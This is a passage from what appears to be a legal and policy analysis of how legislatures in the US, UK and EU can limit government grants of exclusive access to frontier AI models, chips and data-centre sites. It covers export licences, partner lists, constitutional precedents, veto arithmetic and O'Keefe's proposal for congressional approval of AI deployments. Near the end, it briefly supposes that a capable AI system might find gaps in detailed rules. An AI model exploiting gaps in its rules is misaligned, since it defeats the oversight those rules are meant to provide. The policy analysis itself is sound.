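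Dalrymple's evidence is uneven. He writes that the East India Company carried about three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. Marcuzzi and Terzi warn that the data for that decade cover only British trade, and that any share based on them is an upper bound because the company had already lost its monopoly in India. Dalrymple also concedes that the American state still has the "whip hand", citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon could brand Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it had other developers to buy from, whereas Parliament had no alternative to the East India Company in 1773.

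### The reply from competition

Even Gautam Mukunda, who advocates curbing the AI industry, writes in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), "No company is monopolizing AI yet." Five developers have enough compute to compete at the frontier, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Customers who dislike one developer's terms can switch to another or wait for a similar model they can download.

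This is a good answer to the claim that any one company has a monopoly over frontier models. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about a particular grant if the grant is short. The partners had GPT-5.6 for thirteen days before the public did, and their head start ended long before an open model was likely to match it. A year-long privilege, however, would lose much of its value as open models caught up.

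Open models do much less to loosen control over compute. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that anyone running an open model still needs chips and cloud capacity, and that the companies that control them can favour their own products.

The existence of competitors does not invalidate the historical analogy either. The English East India Company's charter bound only English subjects, and Dutch, French and Portuguese ships sailed to Asia throughout. The company therefore held a monopoly that shut out merchants in Bristol, even though it competed with traders in Amsterdam. Similarly, ByteDance's chip licence may greatly affect a smaller company in Beijing without affecting Google. A legislature therefore has to ask how a particular grant affects the people it excludes.

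### The withdrawal test

A privilege comes from the market if the holder would still have something that others could not get after the government withdrew its act and did nothing else. If the advantage would disappear, it comes from the government. The act must be defined to include any ban that makes an exemption valuable, or this test gives the wrong answer.

A private exclusive contract creates a privilege that comes from the market. Suppose a cloud provider reserves a block of chips for one AI developer, and the developer agrees to buy from nobody else. The contract keeps those chips from other customers and the developer's business from other providers. No official granted this privilege, so it stays in place because there is no government grant to withdraw.

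The test should count only state acts that treat the holder differently from other people. Court enforcement of the contract does not count, unlike the state's past support for a charter, because courts enforce contracts for everyone and a competitor is free to sign a similar deal with another provider. Private exclusivity can also end without a change in the law. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the two companies relaxed the arrangement, and OpenAI now gets much of its compute from Oracle and CoreWeave.

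An exclusive contract may reserve chips or give a cloud provider the sole right to resell a developer's model. Under a resale agreement, the developer may have no control over the chips that run its model and so cannot switch them to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Resale agreements can also differ in how revenue and compute costs are handled. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute, whereas Anthropic recorded all of the revenue, paid for the compute and gave the provider a share. Investigators should therefore ask who controls the chips as well as who pays for them. If the terms shut rivals out unfairly, the remedy lies in competition law.

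By contrast, the privilege an export licence gives comes from government. Tencent could lawfully import 75,000 H200 chips from Nvidia only because BIS had licensed the sale. If BIS cancelled the licence and kept the ban, Tencent would lose its access. If Congress abolished the licence requirement, American law would let any Chinese company buy H200s, and Tencent's licence would be worthless. Either change would end Tencent's privilege.

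Congress could end Tencent's privilege by cancelling its licence, which would shut Tencent out along with its unlicensed competitors, or by abolishing the licence requirement, which would let them all in. A bill that only declared existing licences void would shut them all out, which the members of Congress who want stricter controls would prefer. Beijing separately approves each purchase, so a Chinese requirement might remain even if Congress abolished the American one.

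Events in the summer of 2026 came close to testing whether the privileges of trusted partners came from government or from the market. Once the Commerce Department lifted its ban on Mythos 5, the roughly 100 exempted partners no longer needed their exemption. The head start that trusted partners had with GPT-5.6 ended just as quickly once the administration approved the public launch. OpenAI had wanted an open launch from the beginning, so it had no reason to keep its partner list once officials stopped asking for one.

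Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in September. If officials had been approving those partners and Congress told them to stop, the partners would probably keep their privileged access, because Anthropic could keep the same list. Only the government's approval power would disappear. Ending that power may be well worth doing, but a bill's sponsor should not promise excluded companies that doing so will get them the model.

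For a data centre on public land, the answer depends on when the government withdraws the lease. If it does so before construction, the tenant loses a site and perhaps a quick connection to a large power supply. A company with dozens of other data centres will build elsewhere, but a small developer that put all its money into the site may have no alternative. Once the building is running, the tenant has spent billions on it and has probably signed contracts to rent out its capacity. It could move the chips, but not the power lines or the cooling system. If it had to leave, it would still keep the customers, revenue and trained models it had gained by then. A privilege that came entirely from government in the first year may therefore come largely from the market by the fifth, so a legislature that wants to undo such a grant should act early.

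### When a grant strengthens a company that already leads

Many grants go to companies that were already ahead, and in those cases the test gives only a partial answer. An investigator can estimate the government's contribution by measuring how much the holder's position has improved since just before the grant, then subtracting the growth of similar companies that received no grant. This is difficult because, with five leading developers, there may be no similar company. But even a rough estimate shows whether repeal would matter.

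The H200 licences matter much more to the buyers than to the main seller. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly a million H100 equivalents. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May would have nearly doubled the Chinese total if they had all arrived. For Nvidia, that was less than a third of the number of chips it shipped in a single quarter, even if the AMD chips among them are counted as Nvidia's. Cancelling the licences would take away most of what ByteDance and Tencent stood to gain from them, but would barely affect Nvidia's dominance of chip design.

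American cloud providers are in a similar position in Southeast Asia. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, they can receive advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia without the licence that a local company needs. If BIS withdrew this exemption, both would need a licence. The local company would no longer be at a legal disadvantage, but it would still be competing for chips against companies that buy far more of them. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. That gives Nvidia a strong reason to look after them.

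A government can also strengthen a company it never meant to help. After the United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official exports to China paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. That comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, which may overstate Huawei's position. Huawei gained because the United States restricted its competitor, so anyone looking only at licences and exemptions would miss the effect. If the controls ended, Huawei would face stronger competition at home, but it would keep the customers and manufacturing experience it had gained while Nvidia's sales were restricted.

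## Checking that the legislature has the power to act

Congress can do nothing directly about the customers Huawei gained in China. It can act on the licences, leases and exemptions that American officials hand out, and the argument that the Constitution lets it do so is short:

1. The executive makes most grants with power that a statute delegated to it.
2. A later statute can narrow or withdraw what an earlier one delegated.
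3. Congress controls federal money and federal property, so it can set terms for any grant that uses either.
4. The president's own constitutional powers cover only a few of the grants.

If all four are true, Congress can limit most grants by passing an ordinary law. They are mostly true, but the first does not cover OpenAI's customer list of June 2026, and the fourth is less certain for military uses of AI.

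### Where the power behind each grant comes from

| Grant | Source of the power | What the president would have left if Congress forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to sell H200 chips to China | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Very little, for civilian chips |
| The June ban on foreign use of Mythos 5, and the exemption for trusted partners | The same act, which Lutnick cited | Very little, unless the use was military |
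| A place at the front of Nvidia's queue | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Very little |
| A data-centre site at Oak Ridge | Statutes on the Energy Department's land | Nothing |
| Chips for G42 in Abu Dhabi | The Constitution for the negotiation, the 2018 act for the exports | The power to negotiate, but not to approve the shipment |
| The GPT-5.6 customer list | No statute that officials have named | The ability to ask |
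| A model reserved for the armed forces | Spending and procurement laws, and command of the forces | A disputed amount |

Congress's power to act is clearest for export controls. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, points out that a president has no inherent authority to stop a private company from selling its products abroad. The power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress, and the Commerce Department can use it only because Congress has delegated it.

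Lawyers disagreed about whether the June directive to Anthropic stayed within the power Congress had delegated. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, while Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described it as an unprecedented use of export control law. Congress can act whichever view is right. If the 2018 act covered the directive, Congress can amend the act, and if it didn't, Congress can state that Lutnick never had this power.

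The GPT-5.6 list is different because officials need no statute to make an informal request of a company, so there is no delegation to withdraw. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*, a law firm's commentary on the June order, suggests that the president may lack the power to make developers take part without new legislation. That limit could help a developer willing to refuse, but OpenAI went along without a legal order. Congress does have power over the officials, since it created their departments, defines their duties and funds their salaries. It could forbid the Commerce Department to make a company's export licences depend on whom the company serves, but it would have much more trouble stopping the president from calling a chief executive with a request.

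Withdrawing a delegation is also harder when several statutes support the same action. An earlier export control law expired in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents mostly kept its controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. If Congress only removed AI models from the 2018 act, a president might try the same substitution. But IEEPA does not let a president restrict "informational materials", and federal courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok on that ground, as Del Terzo recounts. It is unclear whether a model's answers count as informational materials. A careful bill would therefore forbid the grant of exclusive control under any law, instead of repealing one source of authority for it.

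### Money and property

The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. It also gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property and make rules for it. In *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), the Supreme Court repeated its earlier view that this power over public land is "without limitations".

Congress can therefore decide who may lease the Energy Department's sites, who may use its supercomputers, and whether the government keeps its Intel shares. The property power is especially useful for the AMD partnership at Oak Ridge. The companies supply equipment and capital, so refusing to pay for the machines would not necessarily stop the project, but Congress can set the terms for using the federal laboratory that houses them. A department that pays to send questions to Claude, however, owns no part of the model, so Congress would have to act through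 the terms of the purchase.

Keeping a customer list for a new model costs the government almost nothing except staff time. Because appropriations fund officials' salaries, Congress can prohibit officials from spending paid time on such a list.

This power is stronger in law than it has recently been in practice. According to Del Terzo, the first Trump administration moved about $3.6 billion of military construction money to sections of border wall that Congress had declined to fund, and the courts largely avoided ruling on the merits before President Biden cancelled the project. Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026) report in *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* that Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, now claims a president may also refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated. This claim threatens programmes more than prohibitions, because a fund to buy computing time for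 universities achieves nothing if officials do not spend the money, whereas a ban on spending money to run a partner list only requires them to stop.

### The three categories of Youngstown

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued and the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three. Judges have since relied less on the majority's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had said about them:

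- The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. He has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate, and a challenger will probably lose.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share power or nobody is sure who has it.
- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

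Truman's seizure fell into the last category even though no statute expressly prohibited seizing steel mills. Congress had set out three procedures for taking over private plants or dealing with such emergencies, and Truman had used none of them.

Licensing the H200 under the 2018 act belongs in the first category, provided officials follow the act. Approving OpenAI's customers without a statute probably belongs in the second. If Congress barred officials by law from approving a developer's customers except by a published procedure, approving them by telephone would fall in the third category, and the president would have to show that the Constitution gives him this power and bars Congress from regulating it.

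Congressional silence, on the other hand, helps the executive. Jackson warned that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" can invite a president to act alone. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute expressly allowed it, partly because it took related laws as a sign that Congress accepted such measures. The Commerce Department has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, and Congress has left the practice alone. Officials could one day say that Congress has left trusted-partner lists alone too.

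### Clear authority for major matters

Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court has sometimes rejected a president's claim to a very large power under an old or vague statute because Congress had not clearly granted it. The Court used the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from forcing a nationwide shift away from coal, and in 2023 to stop Biden from cancelling $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules.

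President Trump declared emergencies over drugs and the trade deficit and put tariffs on goods from nearly every country, citing IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that this word does not include the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to foreign transactions, including blocking and prohibiting them, and none raises revenue. The government had already conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so Trump had no other authority to rely on.

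The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reason, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters thought the statute did authorise tariffs, and Justice Kavanaugh also wrote for them that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. No majority has therefore said that an export control needs especially clear authority from Congress.

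Even the three justices who applied the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch asks whether the president would have any power of his own without the statute, while Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context. Del Terzo applies Gorsuch's test to chips and gets different answers for civilian and military uses. The president would have no power of his own over civilian chips and cloud services, so a court following Gorsuch should require clear authorization from Congress. For chips that go into weapons, the president could at least argue that his command of the armed forces gives him such power. The 2018 act is also more specific than IEEPA, because Congress wrote it for export controls and required agencies to consult one another.

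The November rule on renting chips abroad looks more exposed to this kind of challenge than the June directive, because it reaches data centres worldwide, while the directive concerned two models from one company. An unwritten licensing system may be the hardest to attack, because a court applies the doctrine by reading the statute the government relies on, and officials who only make requests don't cite one.

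The tariff ruling gives little help to anyone who wants to challenge the 25 percent charge on H200 chips. Trump imposed that charge under Section 232 of the 1962 trade act, which the Court took care to distinguish from IEEPA. Section 232 mentions duties, and the Court had held in 1976 that it allows licence fees on imports. The justices also refused to read "regulate" in IEEPA as including taxes, partly because IEEPA covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. That reasoning is more useful to a challenger, so the better basis for a challenge is Dong's argument that the chip tariff is really a charge on exports.

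### What the president can claim as his own

A government lawyer defending exclusive control would do best to concede Congress's power over civilian chips and public land and contest its power over military systems, diplomacy and secrets. The lawyer would argue that the president, as commander of the armed forces, must be able to choose his weapons and deny them to others. If a model can find flaws in an enemy's air defences, deciding who may use it is then a military decision. The lawyer would add that the president conducts foreign relations and cannot bargain with Abu Dhabi if Congress may rewrite each promise. The third argument would be that the president controls national secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a worker at a submarine base whom the Navy had refused a security clearance, the Supreme Court said that this authority comes primarily from the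 Constitution and exists apart from any grant by Congress. An enemy could learn a good deal from a published list of who has the best hacking model, and why.

The claim about command is sound for operations but much weaker for supply. Truman's lawyers argued that troops in Korea needed steel. Jackson replied that the Constitution gives Congress the job of raising and supporting armies, and that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command." Congress decides what the forces buy and on what terms. Jackson would have given the president the widest latitude to use force against the outside world, but he would not have extended that latitude to force turned inward in a lawful dispute between industry and labour. Choosing which American banks and hospitals may use Mythos 5 is also directed inward, even if the reason for it is a foreign threat.

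Congress can refuse to buy a targeting model, and it can probably buy one on condition that a human approves each strike. It is much more doubtful that Congress can tell a general not to use the model in a particular battle. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists how far Congress can control government AI through purchasing conditions as an open research question. O'Keefe, writing alone, argues that the executive should need congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Such a rule would be legally safest for domestic policing and most vulnerable to challenge for battlefield use.

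On foreign affairs, government lawyers often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in external relations. But the company in that case had sold machine guns to Bolivia in breach of an embargo that Congress had authorised by joint resolution, so the president was acting with Congress's approval. The better precedent for the executive is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had ordered the State Department to put "Israel" on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem if they asked, and the Court let the president disobey because only he can recognise foreign sovereigns. Approving 35,000 chips for G42 does not involve that power, so although the president is free to make promises to the Emirates, he needs authority under the 2018 act to approve the export.

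Control of secrets is the strongest of the three claims, but it doesn't give the president exclusive control of the resource. Egan concerned access to information that the government held, whereas Mythos 5 belongs to Anthropic. Congress has also made its own secrecy rules before, in the atomic energy acts, which defined a category of restricted data that is secret by statute. A law that limited partner lists could avoid most of the conflict by sending the sensitive details to congressional committees and publishing only the criteria and the legal basis.

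Gorsuch's test sorts foreign-affairs powers into those the president holds independently and those Congress delegates to him. Kavanaugh wrote that this sorting would be "novel and jurisprudentially chaotic", and his objection applies to any check of Congress's power in this area. The objection is reasonable for chips, because the same chips can train a model for a weapon or for a shopping assistant. That uncertainty is a reason for Congress to name the civilian uses it intends to cover, so that a dispute over weapons doesn't invalidate the rest of the law.

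### Limits on what Congress may pass

The Constitution forbids the simplest check, which would let either chamber cancel a grant by its own vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let either chamber overrule the immigration service's decisions to let people stay in the country. The House of Representatives had used it to pass a resolution to deport Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Within weeks, it applied the same rule to vetoes that both chambers pass together without the president's signature.

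A clause letting the Senate strike a company off a trusted-partner list would fail for the same reason. It could also make things worse if a court struck down the clause but kept the rest of the law. In *Chadha*, the Court struck down the House's veto but left the official's power in place, so the executive kept the delegated power without the check. A drafter who attaches an unusual control to a delegated power should specify that the power ends if a court strikes down the control.

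Congress also may not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial. The ban applies to spending bills too. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of a 1943 spending bill that stopped the pay of three federal employees whom a House committee considered subversive.

A law can name a company without being a bill of attainder. The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market named both companies, and the federal appeals court in Washington rejected their attainder claim because the law addressed a future security risk and left them a way to comply. Courts ask whether the burden resembles a historical punishment, whether it serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. A cap on how many advanced chips any Chinese buyer may receive should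 easily pass this test. If legislators gave speeches about punishing Nvidia and then barred only Nvidia from getting licences, the company would have a much stronger claim.

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the government can owe damages when it breaks a contract. What Congress would have to pay depends on the form of the grant:

- An export licence is usually cheap to cancel. The Commerce Department's rules let it revoke licences without notice, and in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993) a federal appeals court found no taking when the government revoked permits to import rifles.
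- A contract can be expensive. In 1989 Congress changed the banking rules and broke promises that regulators had made to savings banks that took over failing ones. The Supreme Court held the government liable in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Many federal purchasing contracts let the government end them early and pay only for work done, so the clause on termination deserves a look before anybody drafts a repeal.
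- A lease falls in between. Two oil companies paid $156 million for the right to explore off North Carolina, and a 1990 statute then delayed their plans. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) the Court made the government give the money back. For a data centre that a tenant has already built, the bill could be far larger.

The legislature still has the power to act despite these costs, but a committee that ignores them may unintentionally vote for a very large payment to the company it meant to restrain.

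Free-speech protections limit some methods more than others. Developers can argue that writing and distributing software is expression, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2000 that the source code of an encryption program has First Amendment protection. It is unsettled how far a model's weights or answers count as the developer's speech. According to Harvard Law Review, the exemption for published software in existing export rules also reflects free-speech values. Developers could also cite the White House science office, which posted when Trump signed the June order that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted by Haug Partners). The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the TikTok law against a free-speech claim in 2025, mainly because of the data that China could have collected on 170 million American users.

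Laws that limit what officials may do are the safest kind to defend in court. A law that forbids officials to choose a developer's customers raises hardly any speech problem, because it leaves the developer freer than before, whereas a law that forces the developer to serve everyone raises a serious one. A limit on what officials may grant in future also usually avoids problems under the attainder and compensation rules, because it punishes nobody and takes no property.

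Finally, no Congress can bind the next. If a 2027 statute required a two-thirds vote to authorise exclusive control of a frontier model, a bare majority in 2029 could repeal it. Contracts signed by the executive can be harder to undo. Later Congresses can break a ten-year contract with a cloud provider, but they may have to pay compensation. A legislature that worries about long grants should therefore limit the length of these commitments before officials sign them.

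### The votes in January 2027

A president can veto any of these laws, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Lau and colleagues report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The calculations below assume that every member votes.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 435 | 100 |
| Votes to override | 290 | 67 |
| Reported Democratic seats | at least 259 | 56 |
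| Republicans needed | at most 31 | 11 |

That is about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators, if no Democrat defects. The House count left three seats open, and if Democrats won all three, they would need 28 Republicans.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members who vote, so absences help a little. If all 56 Democratic senators voted to override, at most 28 Republicans could vote against them, so 16 would have to miss the vote. If every senator voted, 11 Republicans would have to support the override. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats before a bill could even reach the president.

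Shortly before the election, Trump told a podcast, "I'll become Mr. Veto," but added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

In the tariff case, Gorsuch argued that Congress can delegate a power by a bare majority, since the president will gladly sign the law, but will usually need two-thirds to take the power back, because few presidents sign away their own authority. He wrote that once courts read a doubtful statute in the president's favour, the power may be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026). *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes the same asymmetry.

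Kavanaugh answered that Congress has other means of pressure, and Dreeben and colleagues support him with historical examples. In 1976 President Ford signed the National Emergencies Act, which ended four standing emergencies and had passed the House by 388 to 5. In 2023 Biden signed legislation ending the Covid emergency early. In late 2025 Trump signed the annual defence bill, which repealed two old authorisations for war in Iraq and had passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20.

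These examples are weak evidence that Congress can take away a power the president is still using. Biden had already announced that he would end the emergency a month later, and the wars in Iraq that Congress had authorised were long over. When Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency that Trump was using to pay for his border wall, he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him. Trump was also using his power over AI models and chips in 2026, so he might veto an attempt to end that too.

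Spending conditions are better evidence for Kavanaugh's side. President Obama wanted to move detainees out of Guantanamo Bay. When Congress attached restrictions on transfers to an appropriations bill, he objected but signed it in 2011 to keep the government funded. But when Democrats held up money for the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days in 2026 to get new rules for immigration agents, the bill that ended the dispute did not contain them. Democrats were in the minority then, but from January they will control which spending bills reach the president, who needs twelve of them a year.

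Congress could also put limits in a defence bill. The only veto it overrode in Trump's first term was his December 2020 veto of the defence bill, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported putting chip restrictions into the latest defence bill. Limits on chip licences for China might therefore come close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. There is far less sign of such support for limits on the government's say over models. Only two Republicans signed the House members' letter to Lutnick about the June directive, and the senators who called in August for a statutory framework were all Democrats.

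### Britain and the European Union

In the United Kingdom the legal question is easier. British ministers can still act without Parliament under what remains of the royal prerogative, which Elizabeth I used to grant her patents. Parliament can abolish or replace any of it by ordinary statute, and the statute doesn't have to mention the prerogative. In 1916 the army requisitioned a London hotel and claimed that, under the prerogative, the owner had no legal right to compensation. In *Attorney General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920) the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that Parliament had already covered the subject in an act that required compensation, and that the Crown had to follow the act.

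*Laker Airways v Department of Trade* (1977), a case about air travel, comes closer to the question of exclusive access. Freddie Laker had a statutory licence to run cheap flights between London and New York. In 1976 the trade secretary decided that British Airways should have no British competitor on such routes. He issued guidance to that effect and moved to use the prerogative to withdraw Laker's designation under a treaty with the United States. The Court of Appeal ruled against the minister because Parliament had set up a licensing system meant to allow competition, and he could not use the prerogative to make the licence useless. British ministers control exports under a statute, the Export Control Act 2002, so they could not easily use the prerogative to avoid its limits.

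This protection applies only where Parliament has legislated. Ministers can sign contracts and make voluntary agreements without a specific statute, so a court might have nothing to enforce against a deal that gives the government early use of a model.

Parliament also faces fewer limits than Congress because British courts cannot strike down its acts. When the House of Lords ruled that the Crown owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations the army had destroyed in 1942, Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which cancelled the debt retroactively. Today a company could challenge such an act under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, but a British judge could only declare the act incompatible with the convention, and the act would remain in force.

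In the European Union, by contrast, treaty rules bind both national governments and national parliaments. Under Article 106 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state may not keep a measure for companies with "special or exclusive rights" if the measure breaks the treaty's other rules, including those on competition. Germany once gave its federal employment office the sole right to place job-seekers, including executives, although the office could not serve executives properly. In *Höfner and Elser v Macrotron* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state breaks the treaty if it creates a monopoly that cannot avoid abusing its position, for instance because it plainly cannot meet demand. If a member state made one cloud company the only lawful host for advanced models and the company could not meet demand, a competitor could make the same argument in a national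 court, and the national parliament's approval of the monopoly would be no defence.

Under a 2006 EU directive on financial transparency, special rights include those a state gives to a limited number of companies "otherwise than according to objective, proportional and non-discriminatory criteria". A trusted-partner list with unpublished rules might well fit that description.

Under the treaty's state aid rules (Articles 107 and 108), a government must normally notify the European Commission and wait for approval before giving selected companies cash, cheap land or cheap power. A company that receives unlawful aid must repay it with interest. The rules cover only aid that comes from state resources, so they probably wouldn't apply to a place on a list of early users, which costs the state nothing even if it is valuable to the company.

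Both sets of rules have exceptions. Article 106 lets a state depart from them as far as a public service requires. Article 346 lets it withhold information vital to its security and protect its trade in arms. The arms exception applies to a list of products drawn up in 1958, before general-purpose AI existed. It does not allow a state to distort the market for civilian products, so a European government could use it for a targeting system but would struggle to use it for a chatbot.

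### When the majority supports the executive

Britain's Parliament has almost unlimited legal power over ministers but seldom uses it against them. The government holds office because a majority of the House of Commons supports it. It controls most of the Commons timetable, and its MPs depend on the party for promotion and often for their seats. If they vote down something the prime minister treats as a matter of confidence, they may trigger an election. Jackson noted that Parliament could dismiss the ministers to whom it lent enormous powers in both world wars, but in ordinary times a majority rarely wants to dismiss its own government over a technology contract.

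Members of the majority can still put pressure on the government. In March 2020, 38 Conservative MPs voted against their own government to remove Huawei from Britain's telephone networks. The government had a majority of about 80 but won by only 24 votes. That July, ministers announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027. The official reason was new American sanctions on Huawei in May, so the decision cannot be credited to the rebels alone, but ministers knew they would need the rebels' votes for their planned telecoms security law.

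Partisanship moves Congress more than any shared wish to defend its powers, as O'Keefe and colleagues observe. Congress was supposed to be more independent, because its members do not choose the president and keep their seats if he loses office. Republicans controlled both chambers when the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models in June, and they passed no law about it. Democrats may lose their enthusiasm for limits just as quickly if they win the presidency in 2028.

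A drafter could have the limit take effect in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. It would then have little effect on him and would bind a successor whose party nobody yet knows. That might win votes from some Republicans who would never vote to restrain Trump.

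## Restricting the grant: bans, conditions, approval and expiry

A drafter who can find the votes for a limit, perhaps by postponing it to 2029, must still decide what it should do. Congress could forbid officials to make exclusive grants, require a new law for each one, allow grants that meet certain conditions, or let officials proceed unless it objects in time. Stricter limits do more harm when an exclusive grant is the right choice, as it sometimes is.

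### A general ban with listed exceptions

European public bodies hold maps, weather records and company registers that businesses want to reuse. If an agency gives one company the sole right to reuse them, others can't use them to build competing products. The EU's Open Data Directive of 2019 therefore forbids exclusive arrangements for public-sector data, with a few exceptions. An agency may grant an exclusive right if a service in the public interest needs one, but it must publish the arrangement online two months before it takes effect and review the reason for it at least every three years.

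Libraries and museums have more freedom to grant exclusive rights. A company that pays to scan old books wants time to earn its money back, so exclusivity may generally last up to ten years. If it runs longer, it must be reviewed in the eleventh year and every seven years after that. The library gets a free copy of the scans, which others can reuse once the exclusivity ends.

The directive also covers deals that don't formally grant exclusive rights but are likely to leave other users with less access. The agency must publish and review these deals on the same timetable. Legislative drafters could copy this rule almost word for word to cover partner lists that aren't labelled exclusive.

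The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 is stricter about data that public bodies have to protect, such as trade secrets and personal records. An agency may give one user exclusive rights over such data only if a product or service in the general interest would otherwise be impossible, and for no more than 12 months. Agencies had until December 2024 to end older deals that broke this rule. The 2019 directive allows much more time, and some exclusive contracts from before July 2013 can run until 2043. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving both sets of rules into a single law, the Data Act.

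The main advantage of banning exclusive deals is that officials have to justify each exception, and nobody has to predict how a deal might go wrong. A ban suits models better than chips, because many companies can use the same model if there is enough compute to run it, while allocating scarce chips always leaves someone out.

Congress could not copy the European rules unchanged. Twelve months of exclusive control over a frontier model is far too long when open-weight competitors are only about four months behind. The rules also cover data that a public body holds, whereas Lutnick was deciding who could use a model that belonged to Anthropic. And they exempt data that a state protects for defence or national security. American officials would probably give that reason for most of their grants, so a ban with the same exemption would cover very little.

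### Prior approval by statute

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress should have to pass a law before the executive can use advanced AI where abuse would do the most harm. Like Davidson and colleagues, he worries that AI systems would obey orders that soldiers and civil servants might refuse. He adds that a single system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The Senate already confirms department heads, and O'Keefe thinks AI systems with similar power should get as much scrutiny.

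His scheme would work like this:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases". O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments. Many agencies would be entirely exempt.
2. A statute prohibits AI in these uses by default. O'Keefe compares it to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the army out of law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.
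3. Congress approves some things in advance. These include narrow AI systems, which are unlikely to displace civil servants on a dangerous scale, and the testing and development of new systems, without which agencies would have nothing to propose.
4. Agencies build and test prototypes on a generous budget, which helps to attract suppliers who know that Congress may reject the result.
5. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal. It describes the system, its safeguards and its test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes the agency may make.
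6. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and passes an ordinary law that permits this one deployment. For a risky system, it could add an expiry date or provide that any breach of the safeguards voids the approval.
7. Officials who wilfully use a system without approval face civil and criminal penalties, as do suppliers who wilfully help them.

O'Keefe prefers this to relying on detailed rules because nobody can foresee every choice that goes into an AI system, and a clever system may find the gaps in any rule. Members of Congress can more easily judge a specific proposal, much as senators judge a nominee's record and temperament at a confirmation hearing.

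He also answers the objection that Congress is too gridlocked and too ignorant of technology for the job. He finds the concern reasonable but thinks automating the executive without much closer oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. He proposes a congressional AI research office to supply the missing expertise, with separate majority and minority staffs, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers for examining classified systems. He concedes that the office alone is unlikely to wake Congress from "its current slumber".

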